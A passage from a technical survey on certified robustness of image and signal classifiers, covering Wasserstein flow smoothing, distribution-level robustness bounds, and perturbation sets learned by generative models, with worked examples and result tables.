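A flow δ assigns one number to each pair of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically. The number is the mass that moves right or down, and it is negative when mass moves left or up. A 28×28 image has 2·27·28 = 1,512 such pairs. Applying δ to an image x gives a new image Δ(x, δ), in which each pixel has gained what flowed in and lost what flowed out, so the total mass does not change.

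Suppose that transport costs count horizontal plus vertical steps (the Manhattan distance). Then

W(x, x′) = min ‖δ‖₁ over all flows δ with Δ(x, δ) = x′.

Mass m that moves k steps crosses k borders between pixels, so it adds km to ‖δ‖₁, and km is exactly its transport cost. For example, moving 0.1 of the mass two pixels to the right takes a flow of 0.1 across each of two borders, so ‖δ‖₁ is 0.2. Conversely, every flow can be broken down into such moves.

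In a single row of pixels, only one flow turns x into x′. If x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and x′ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), a mass of 0.1 must cross each border between pixels. On a grid, mass can also circulate around a square of four pixels without changing the image, so many flows turn x into x′. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest norm among these flows.

The flow formulation turns a Wasserstein ball around an image into an ℓ1 ball in the space of flows. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a smoothing certificate for ℓ1 balls using Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero.

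### Why flows have to add up

A smoothing certificate compares the votes on the original image x with the votes on the attacked image x̃. The defender receives only x̃ and adds noise to that. The proof therefore needs to relate noise on x̃ to noise on x, and flows make this possible because they are additive:

Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′).

If the attacker used the flow δ and the defender draws a random flow η, the classifier receives Δ(x̃, η) = Δ(x, δ + η), which is the original image with the noise centred on δ instead of zero. With x fixed, the base classifier's output depends only on the flow, so the certificate only has to bound how much the votes can change when the centre of the noise moves by ‖δ‖₁.

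The proof would fail for noise without this property. For example, if the defender moved a random share of each pixel's mass to its neighbour, the noisy copies of x̃ would not match shifted noisy copies of x, because a 10% share is a different amount of mass in x̃ than in x. Rotations of digital images have a similar problem. Each rotation interpolates between pixels, so rotating by 5° twice does not give quite the same image as rotating by 10° once.

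Additivity holds exactly for flows only because Levine and Feizi allow noisy images to have negative pixel values. The base classifier learns to handle such images by training on them.

### The certified radius

If the entries of η are independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ, then shifting the centre of this noise by a flow of ℓ1 norm ρ changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(√2·ρ/σ).

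Let p again be the winning class's probability under the noise. For an image at distance ρ, the winning class has a probability of at least p·exp(−√2·ρ/σ), and all other classes together have at most (1 − p)·exp(√2·ρ/σ). The winning class stays ahead as long as the first number is at least as large as the second, which gives

ρ = (σ/(2√2))·ln(p/(1 − p)).

This radius is for Manhattan distance, but the attacks measure Euclidean distance between pixels. Manhattan distance is at most √2 times as large, so dividing ρ by √2 gives a valid radius for Euclidean costs:

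R = (σ/4)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is 0.0115. In colour images, independent noise in each channel gives the same guarantee.

The same inequality allows a larger radius. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the winning class keeps its majority as long as the other classes together stay at or below 1/2. Setting (1 − p)·exp(√2·ρ/σ) equal to 1/2 and converting to Euclidean costs gives a radius of (σ/2)·ln(1/(2(1 − p))). At p = 0.99, the radius is 1.96σ instead of 1.15σ.

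Levine and Feizi estimate a lower bound on p from 10,000 noisy copies at 95% confidence, lower than the 99.9% common elsewhere. Even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.9997, so R cannot exceed about 2.03σ.

### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified.

| Noise on flows | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
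|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 |
| MNIST, σ = 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST, σ = 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.00005 | 87.01% | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.0001 | 83.39% | 0.000179 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.0002 | 77.57% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.0005 | 68.75% | 0.000209 |

In the rows with the least noise for each dataset, the median equals the sampling cap of 2.03σ. At least half of the images therefore received the same label on all 10,000 copies, and more samples would have given larger radii.

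As a baseline, Levine and Feizi added Laplace noise directly to the pixels. Moving mass m by at least one pixel changes the ℓ1 distance by at most 2m, so an ℓ1 certificate implies a Wasserstein certificate. According to the formulas, the certified radius should be smaller by only a factor of √2 for the same p. In practice, the best median radius with pixel noise on MNIST was 0.0062, less than half the 0.0132 from their main method.

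The rest of the difference comes from the base classifier, which had 94.95% accuracy with flow noise and 89.32% with pixel noise at σ = 0.01. The total brightness of a k×k patch, for example, could show whether a stroke passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent errors to this total, with a variance of k²σ². Flow noise inside the patch only moves mass between its pixels, so only the 4k flows across its border affect the total, and the variance is 4kσ². For a 10×10 patch, the variances are 100σ² with pixel noise and 40σ² with flow noise. Flow noise is worse for a single pixel, with a variance of 4σ² compared with σ², but larger regions carry more of the information about the digit.

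### What the radii mean in moved mass

A radius of 0.0132 covers moving 1.32% of the mass by one pixel, or 0.132% by ten pixels. For a digit with the total brightness of 100 white pixels, about average for MNIST, this means moving 1.3 white pixels by one position. Such a change is local, but it can turn a pixel from white to black, which no ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1 allows. However, rotating a digit by 5° produces an image at a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, about 38 times the median certified radius.

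The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.000223 covers moving 0.0223% of the mass by one pixel. It is about 60 times smaller than the MNIST radius, mostly because images are normalised by their total brightness. A CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values average 0.5 has a total brightness of 1,536, compared with about 100 for a digit. Before normalisation, the CIFAR-10 radius lets about a third of one colour value's full range move to a neighbouring pixel, roughly a quarter of what the MNIST radius allows. The exact attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 30.3% at a radius of 0.001, which in the same CIFAR-10 image amounts to moving one and a half full-intensity colour values by one pixel.

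Levine and Feizi also tested their smoothed classifiers against the 2019 attack, using gradients averaged over 128 noisy copies. On both datasets, the smoothed classifiers were much more robust to this attack than an undefended network. On MNIST, they also did better than adversarial training at small radii, but adversarial training did better at large radii. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did better overall.

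On MNIST, the attack needed a median radius about 100 times the median certified radius. Some of this gap reflects the weakness of the 2019 attack, since Hu and colleagues' changes cut the radius needed against an undefended MNIST network by a factor of more than three. The certificate is also loose, because the tighter formula would give a radius of about 0.023 from the votes behind the median of 0.0132. Converting from Manhattan to Euclidean distance can lose up to another factor of √2. The 2020 experiments did not include the smoothed classifier, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain under the stronger attacks.

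### Heartbeats instead of images

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, applied both the attack and the certificate to electrocardiograms. Mass moves along the time axis, so a slightly early heartbeat is close to the original in Wasserstein distance, although its ℓ1 distance can be large.

In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals of the two signals. The attack can therefore bring a signal back into the ball by gradient descent on the distance. Wang and colleagues found that this works better after clipping the signal to an ℓ∞ ball, which keeps the search close to the original signal. Their attack fooled classifiers on up to 100%, 74% and 62% of examples in three ECG datasets, and in most cases it succeeded more often than an ℓ∞ attack with a comparable largest change.

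Flow smoothing should suit one-dimensional signals better than images, because the flow between two signals is unique and Manhattan and Euclidean distances are the same. The certified range was still small. At σ = 0.01, certified accuracy could reach 100% at radii below 0.01 and fell as the radius grew. Wang and colleagues averaged the classifier's outputs over only 100 noisy copies. Even if all 100 copies received the same label, the 95% lower bound on p would be 0.970, which supports a radius of at most about 0.012 at this σ. Certificates at larger radii would need more samples to count as proofs.

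Wang and colleagues also ran the smoothed classifier on adversarial signals that had fooled the original one. With σ = 0.1, it recovered some accuracy against small attacks but gained little beyond a distance of about 0.06, where the altered ECG was still hard to tell from the original by eye. When the attack had a looser ℓ∞ limit (0.2 instead of 0.1), the gain was very small at every distance on both datasets. They suggest designing a flow representation specifically for time series, since they took theirs from a method for images.

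## Wasserstein balls around a data distribution

The Wasserstein distance can also compare two whole populations of images. The mass at each point is then the probability that the classifier receives that image, rather than the brightness of a pixel, and moving mass means replacing images with altered versions. The adversary's budget limits the average change over the population, so the adversary can leave most images alone and alter a few heavily. The guarantee covers the classifier's average loss or accuracy on the altered population, not its answer on any particular image.

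Let P₀ be the distribution of labelled inputs and d a distance between inputs, such as the ℓ2 distance. A coupling pairs inputs from P₀ with inputs from another distribution P. The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁(P₀, P) is the smallest average distance d between paired inputs over all couplings, and the perturbation set contains every P with W₁(P₀, P) ≤ ε. Usually d is set to infinity when the labels differ, so altered inputs keep their labels and the class proportions stay fixed.

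Other versions of the distance use the average of dᵖ for some p above 1. When p = ∞, the ball limits the largest movement instead. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that this case essentially recovers the usual threat model, in which the adversary may move every input by up to ε. At the same ε, the ball for the average movement is larger, because it also allows the adversary to move one input in ten by 10ε and leave the rest unchanged.

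### From certified radii to population accuracy

Pointwise certificates already bound accuracy on a shifted population. Suppose a classifier labels every image correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and an adversary moves the images by at most 0.05 on average, measured in the same distance. Changing the classifier's answer on an image requires moving it by at least 0.5. If the adversary does this to a share s of the population, the average movement is at least 0.5s, so s is at most 0.05/0.5 = 10%, and accuracy on the shifted population is at least 90%.

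If the budget limits the average squared movement to 0.05², the same argument gives a share of at most (0.05/0.5)² = 1%, because squaring gives large movements more weight.

When the radii differ, the worst adversary starts with the images that are cheapest to flip. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright with reducing the exact calculation to a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items per unit of weight and may split the last item. Take ten equally common images. The classifier gets one wrong, and the other nine have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and six times 0.5. With a budget of 0.05, the adversary proceeds as follows:

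1. The misclassified image costs nothing and contributes 10% error.
2. Flipping the image with radius 0.1 costs 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and adds 10%.
3. Flipping the image with radius 0.2 costs 0.02 and adds another 10%.
4. The remaining 0.02 pays for two thirds of the image with radius 0.3, which adds 6.7%.

The error is at most 36.7%. The split in the last step means that the adversary alters this image two times out of three.

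Using certified radii in the calculation gives an upper bound on the error, because they never exceed the true distances to the nearest counterexample. Using distances found by an attack gives a lower bound, because they are never smaller than the true distances. If each smoothing certificate can fail with probability up to 0.1%, the upper bound must also allow for an average of up to one false certificate per thousand images.

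### A price on movement instead of a limit

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derived a bound on the worst-case loss that does not require pointwise certificates. They measure movement by a cost c, typically the squared ℓ2 distance, and call the limit on its average ρ. Finding the worst distribution in the ball is intractable for deep networks, so they charge the adversary a price γ per unit of cost instead. The problem then splits into a separate one for each input z₀:

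φ(z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀)],

where ℓ is the loss. For any shift with average cost at most ρ, the average loss equals the average of ℓ − γc plus γ times the average cost. The first part is at most the average of φ over the original inputs, and the second is at most γρ. Therefore

worst-case average loss ≤ γρ + average of φ.

This holds for every γ ≥ 0, and the smallest value over all γ equals the worst-case loss exactly.

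Computing φ still means maximising over all altered inputs, and a neural network's loss can have many peaks. A large enough γ solves this problem. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has Lipschitz constant L, the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction. The squared distance, multiplied by γ, curves upwards by 2γ. When 2γ exceeds L, the loss minus this penalty curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. With L = 3 and γ = 2, for example, the curvature is at most 3 − 4 = −1. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ L for any cost that curves at least as strongly as half the squared distance.

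A large penalty γ keeps the adversary close to the original inputs. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of moving each input to the point that maximizes its penalized loss, and this cost falls as γ rises. At larger ρ the bound is still valid, but it grows by γ for each extra unit of ρ, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful.

The condition also excludes ReLU networks, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on, which makes L infinite. Sinha and colleagues prove that computing φ for ReLU networks is NP-hard. They use ELU units instead, which replace the ReLU's kink with a smooth curve.

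The bound needs an extra term for sampling error to cover the population, not just a sample. This term shrinks as the training set grows but increases with the complexity of the model class. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be too large for security-critical uses. They suggest computing γρ plus the average of φ on a test set, which avoids the extra term but covers only shifts of that test sample.

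A bound on cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, also limits the error rate. When a model misclassifies an input, it assigns the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the worst-case average loss is 0.1, the model misclassifies at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the shifted inputs.

### Experiments with the penalty

The method is adversarial training whose inner search runs 15 gradient steps per input on the penalised problem. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

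Sinha and colleagues first tested it on points in the plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside. A small ELU network correctly learned a boundary symmetric around the centre, while the same network with ReLU units learned an uneven one. The certificate was almost tight near the radius reached in training.

On MNIST, all methods had at least 99% clean accuracy. The penalty method resisted small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks better than the other training methods did, but it did worse than they did against large attacks. The inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images, but halving the penalty to allow larger changes made concavity fail for over 10% of them. Gradient ascent may then stop at a local maximum below the global one, which makes φ too small and could make the certificate false. The published curves also leave out the sampling-error term, so they illustrate the bound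 but don't prove a value for the population.

In the third experiment, a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The robust version trained against small adversarial changes to the next state, and the team then altered the physics. The table shows the average number of steps before the pole fell or the cart strayed too far, up to a maximum of 400.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
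|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These gains are large, but they are measurements in a few altered environments, not certificates.

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for smooth units by adding Gaussian noise to the input. If the loss lies between 0 and M, its average under noise of standard deviation σ has a gradient with Lipschitz constant at most 2M/σ², for any network. For M = 1, this bound is 8 at σ = 0.5 but 200 at σ = 0.1, so small noise requires a very large penalty on movement and gives a small radius. Yang and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss with noise is no higher than without it. This result is weaker than it seems because they count the noise as part of the allowed movement,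 which leaves the adversary a smaller budget.

### Smoothing a whole distribution

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds accuracy directly and places no conditions on the network. The classifier adds noise to each input once and returns the network's answer, without a majority vote. Let h(x) be the probability that this answer is correct.

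Two inputs at ℓ2 distance r produce noisy copies whose distributions overlap. With Gaussian noise, the probability of any event differs between the two by at most

ψ(r) = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. One such event is a correct answer, so h changes by at most ψ(r). A shift of size ε pairs original and altered inputs at an average distance of at most ε. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ(r) is at most ψ of the average r, so accuracy falls by at most ψ(ε). Concavity matters because the adversary may spend unevenly. If ψ rose faster at larger distances, moving a few inputs a long way could do more damage than moving all of them slightly.

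Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network correctly classifies 84.1% of the noisy copies of every image. A majority vote then classifies every image correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, and the rule from pointwise radii applies. The table compares the guaranteed accuracies.

| Average ℓ2 movement | Majority vote, from pointwise radii | One noisy copy, from ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 80.1% |
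| 0.25 | 50% | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 45.8% |

The majority vote has the better guarantee for small shifts, but it needs thousands of noisy copies to classify each image, while the single-copy classifier needs one forward pass. Kumar and colleagues took about 25 seconds to compute a certificate for the whole distribution from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, whereas certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Sun and colleagues about 14 seconds.

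They also tested the bound on ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where the adversary attacked only the images whose predicted class a small perturbation could change. The smoothed network's certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under this attack.

The theorem can also bound accuracy on clean data, given accuracy on altered data. Some methods make a published dataset "unlearnable" by slightly altering its images, so that networks trained on it do well on similarly altered images but poorly on clean ones. If the changes have an ℓ2 size of at most 0.2 and the network uses noise with σ = 0.4, its clean accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below its accuracy on altered validation images. In experiments, the noise worked as a defence against unlearnable data but substantially reduced overall accuracy.

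### Shifts in colour and brightness

A change in lighting can be large in ℓ2 distance but harmless, so Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by the parameters of a transformation. Their colour shift multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to that channel's parameter, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest parameter vector that turns one into the other, or infinite if none does. As with flows between pixels, the proof requires the shifts to be additive.

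Doubling the red channel of every image corresponds to the vector (1, 0, 0), so the distribution moves by at most 1. With noise of σ = 10 on the parameters, accuracy drops by at most 4 points. For brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform between 0 and a, and accuracy drops by at most ε/a. With a = 12, a shift of 1.2 lowers accuracy by at most 10 points. The proof that the brightness and saturation transformation is additive covers only non-negative parameters.

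For two kinds of shift, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not depend on the distance at all:

- **Hue.** The classifier rotates all hues in the image by the same random angle. A hue-shifted image then produces exactly the same distribution of noisy copies as the original, so ψ is zero. Certified accuracy is 87.9%.
- **Colour.** The classifier keeps one randomly chosen colour channel, rescales it and sets the others to zero. This cancels any colour shift, and certified accuracy is 87.1%.

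These results come from discarding information. The first classifier can still detect differences in hue within an image but not the hues themselves, so it would be poorly suited to a task where absolute colour matters.

If even a small share of the images changes in any other way, such as by gaining a shadow, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distances may not capture more complex shifts, such as changes in weather, which call for learned models of the change.

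### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chu generalises these bounds to losses that have no finite Lipschitz constant. The standard bound adds L·ε to the average loss, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This bound is often far too high for deep networks. A common alternative uses the average size of the gradient, but it is accurate only for very small shifts and is not a true upper bound.

Chu instead considers the largest increase in loss that a movement of at most t can cause at any data point, as a function of t. The bound is the value at ε of the lowest concave curve on or above this function. For example, if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and every image is at distance 0.5 from a change of answer, the function is 0 below t = 0.5 and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve above it rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.5. At ε = 0.05 the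 bound is therefore 0.1, the same 10% that the pointwise conversion gives. For deep networks, where this function is hard to compute, Chu derives a looser version layer by layer. In a regression experiment on real data, it was tighter than the Lipschitz bound.

Le and colleagues question whether a bound on loss is the right target. They prove that ranking classifiers by worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by worst-case error only if the loss is constant on all correct answers for a given label, and constant on all wrong ones. With cross-entropy, which does not meet this condition, a classifier with a robust error close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with zero robust error.

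Even without a distribution shift, a classifier can have a lower cross-entropy loss than another and still make more errors. With two classes, a classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 on every input makes no errors and has a loss of 0.67. Another that gives the right class 0.49 on 60% of inputs and 0.99 on the rest gets 60% of inputs wrong, but its loss is only 0.43. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks whose ranking reversed when the measure changed from error to cross-entropy, although the worst cases were estimated with attacks.

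Those attacks choose several altered versions of each image and how much of the image's mass to send to each, while older attacks send all of it to one version. When the budget limited the average squared movement, the new attack gave the lowest accuracy on every network tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Like any accuracy measured under attack, these are upper bounds on the accuracy a certificate could prove.

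### Where an average guarantee fits

A population bound suits gradual changes that affect many inputs, such as a new camera or different lighting, when average performance matters. It is a poor fit for an attacker who needs to get only one image past a filter, because that image may be among the few that the bound allows to be misclassified. The errors can also fall on one group. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the test set, so a model with a guaranteed accuracy of 90% could still get every image of one class wrong. Since labels cannot change, the bound also does not cover a shift in which some classes become more common.

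The user must also choose ε. Kumar and colleagues' theorem holds for any ε, but a hospital, for example, cannot use it to predict how far next year's scans will be from this year's.

Even without distribution shift, a training sample differs from the population it came from. *Concave Certificates* puts the radius needed to account for this on the order of N^(−1/n) for N samples in n dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, a hundred times more images would shrink this radius by only about 0.15%. Real images fill a small part of pixel space, so the radius may shrink faster than this rate implies. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) similarly concludes that robustness at radius ε on test data typically requires training at a radius larger than ε.

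## Perturbation sets defined by a generative model

Perturbation sets based on norms, LPIPS or the Wasserstein distance all require a rule for how far apart two images are. No formula describes what snow does to a photograph of a street, so Kumar and colleagues suggested learning a model of such changes instead. This model can be a generator trained on examples of the change. The adversary then chooses the latent code from which the generator produces an altered image.

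### From a ball of codes to a set of images

Let g be a generator that takes a latent code z, which is a list of k numbers, and an image x, and returns an altered version of x. The perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, point out that older perturbation sets fit the same form. With g(z, x) = x + z, the set is a norm ball. If g rotates the image x by an angle z, the set contains all rotations of x.

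For a two-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.6) and a generator that changes its brightness, g(z, x) = (1 + z)·x with |z| ≤ 0.5, the perturbation set is the line segment from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.9). The set contains (0.3, 0.9), where the second pixel has changed by 0.3, but not (0.25, 0.6), where only the first pixel has changed, by 0.05.

Learned sets are thin in the same way. If the code has k values and the image has more than k pixels, S(x) has at most k dimensions and contains no norm ball, however small. A proof over such a set therefore does not cover faint pixel noise. The learned generators of Robey and colleagues, for example, use codes of eight numbers.

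The definition has several variants:

- The generator can take the input image along with the code, as above.
- An unconditional generator g(z) takes only a code. One first looks for a code z₀ with g(z₀) ≈ x and then searches nearby codes. The match is rarely exact, so the set surrounds a reconstruction of x.
- The set can be the images on a line between two codes, g((1 − t)z₁ + t·z₂) for t between 0 and 1. This set has a single dimension, which makes it easier to analyse, but it covers only one path from one image to another.
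- The adversary can use any code for a given class, with no original image at all.

A generator's codes are different from a classifier's hidden activations. Some researchers perturb the activations in a middle layer of the classifier and also call this latent adversarial training. An altered activation vector may not correspond to any image, a problem that Voráček and Hein faced with AlexNet features. The set of altered activations also changes from one classifier to the next. A generator's code always produces an image, which then passes through the whole classifier, and the set of images is the same for every classifier.

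### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn g from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

1. The encoder takes both images and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each value of the code.
2. The prior network takes only x and also returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each value.
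3. The decoder g takes x and a code drawn from the encoder's distribution, and tries to reproduce x̃.

The training loss combines the squared difference between the decoder's output and x̃ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the prior. Without the divergence term, the encoder could place the codes of altered images anywhere, and a ball around the prior's mean might miss them.

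After training, the adversary picks a vector u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, and the decoder receives the code z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u. The ball is therefore centred on μ(x), the prior network's mean code for x, and distances are measured in standard deviations.

To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode each pair in a held-out validation set and take the largest length of the vector u. For example, suppose a photograph has a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first latent value, and the encoder puts its foggy version at 2, which is two standard deviations away. If the second value is 1.5 standard deviations away and the code has only these two values, u has length 2.5. A single unusual pair can determine the radius, but for a threat model they prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small. They also prove that if the autoencoder is trained well enough, a ball of bounded radius contains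 a close approximation of each altered image.

An attacker can search this set by running projected gradient descent on u, backpropagating the loss through the classifier and the generator. The codes form an ordinary ℓ2 ball, so the attack does not need the approximate projections that LPIPS and Wasserstein balls require. Latent adversarial training runs this attack on every training image and updates the classifier on the resulting images. Adding noise to the code instead of the pixels gives a smoothing certificate, and a verifier can treat the generator and classifier as one network.

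### Corrupted photographs

Wong and Kolter applied the method to a public set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They used 12 corruptions at the highest severity, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, and left out three kinds of pixel noise. This gave 600,000 altered training images. Training the autoencoder took 22 hours on one graphics card, and adversarial training of the classifier took another 28.

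The rule for choosing the radius gave ε = 28. The evaluation also used three smaller radii, 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, whose balls contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of real corrupted images. The radius partly controls which types of corruption the set includes. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion.

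The table shows accuracy in percent. "Unseen" refers to three corruptions absent from training (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The last three columns give accuracy under a 50-step latent attack.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Unseen | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
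| On random samples from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Latent adversarial | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

At ε = 3.9, latent adversarial training kept 66.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 37.2% for training directly on the corrupted images. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 94.6% against 90.6%. Most of the gain at this radius comes from the generator's extra variety, since training on random samples alone reached 63.3%. Searching for the worst code matters more at ε = 10.2, where it adds 12 points.

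The network trained on the corrupted images classified 87.7% of real corrupted test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 37.2% under a latent attack with a radius that contains only half of those images. The attack must therefore find images unlike the 12 corruptions. Some are probably blends, because codes between those for fog, defocus blur and pixelation decode to mixtures of the three. Others may be artefacts of the generator. Wong and Kolter print examples and consider them reasonable corruptions, but they report no test in which people labelled the images.

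The comparison with ℓ∞ training favours their method, as they acknowledge, because they tested each network on the perturbation set that only their method trains for. The accuracies also depend on one type of gradient attack. The first attacks on Wasserstein balls greatly overestimated robustness, and this attack may not be much closer to the worst case.

The generator was trained to reproduce only corrupted versions of x, so the learned set may leave out the original photograph, and a proof over that set need not cover the unaltered input. Wong and Kolter also trained a version to reproduce both x and its corrupted versions, and its radius was 34 instead of 28.

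### Changes in lighting

The second application uses photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. No lighting condition counts as the unaltered one, so Wong and Kolter trained the generator on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. The task is to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. Accuracy is the percentage of pixels labeled correctly.

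| Training | Real lighting changes | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting condition | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| On all real lighting conditions | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| On random samples from the generator | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Latent adversarial | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

A radius of 17 is large enough to include the codes of all validation pairs. At this radius, latent adversarial training beats training on the real photographs by 8.3 points, but it is 3.5 points worse under real lighting changes. Training on random samples from the generator does worse than training on real photographs in every column, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. The twenty-five real conditions per scene may cover lighting better than the generator's samples.

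At ε = 17, some of the adversarial images have dark shadows that hide objects. The material under a shadow is the same, but a person might not be able to identify it from the image. The full radius therefore seems too large for part of the data, although it came from real pairs.

### Generators trained without pairs

Image pairs are easy to simulate for blur but difficult to photograph for weather. Robey and colleagues need only two separate collections, such as traffic signs in sunshine and traffic signs in snow. The images need no class labels, and the two collections need not show the same signs.

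Their generator takes a sunny image and a random code, and its outputs should follow the same distribution as the snowy images. This requirement is weak, because a generator that turned sunny stop signs into snowy speed-limit signs, and an equal number of sunny speed-limit signs into snowy stop signs, would satisfy it while changing every label. They use the MUNIT architecture, which discourages this by splitting each image into a content code, which it keeps, and a nuisance code, which the adversary may vary. But the split is learned, so there is no proof that the label stays in the content code.

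Robey and colleagues propose three ways to train a classifier with the generator. One adds images generated from random codes, another draws several random codes and trains on those with the highest loss, and a third searches for the worst code by gradient ascent. All three also train on the unaltered images. On subsets of ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with simulated corruptions, they report accuracy gains of up to 30 percentage points over the baselines. These tests used shifted images, without an adversary choosing the code. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes this work and a later chapter on certifying robustness to such shifts.

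Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, need neither pairs nor a second collection. They use StyleGAN, a generator in which one part of the latent code controls coarse features, such as the pose of a face, and another controls fine ones, mostly the colour scheme. They assume the fine part does not affect the label, so the perturbation set of x contains every image that combines the coarse part of x with a realistic fine part.

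The method first optimises a code for each training image to match the decoded image to the original in both pixels and network activations. The attack then draws a random fine part of the code, improves it by gradient ascent within a small box, and restarts up to five times. The perturbation set is not confined to a small radius around the original, so a face can receive completely different colouring.

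The certificate is useful only if every image in the set has the same correct label. That assumption is reasonable when the task is to decide whether a person is smiling, but if the task were to recognise hair colour, many images in the set would have a different correct label. Wong and Kolter add that it isn't obvious in advance what variation a set of this kind will capture.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the method raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.22% to 92.29%, cutting its errors by 21%. Choosing the fine parts at random gave 90.36%. The search had a bigger effect when the generator's training data were unbalanced. In a test with red, green and blue digits, where 99.9% of the generator's training images were red, accuracy was 53.56% for a classifier trained on random colours and 85.00% for one trained on worst-case colours. With balanced colours, random choice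 was slightly better (88.55% against 85.07%). As in the work of Robey and colleagues, these figures measure accuracy on test images that no adversary has altered.

### Attacks with no original image

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the input image. Their generator g(z, y) takes a code and a class label y, so it needs a labelled collection of images for training. The attacker picks a class, such as the digit 3, and searches for a code whose image the target classifier puts in another class. The search minimises a loss with three parts:

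- a term that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong class
- a penalty for moving far from a randomly drawn starting code, which keeps the results varied
- a term that falls as a second classifier, trained together with the generator, becomes more confident in the intended class

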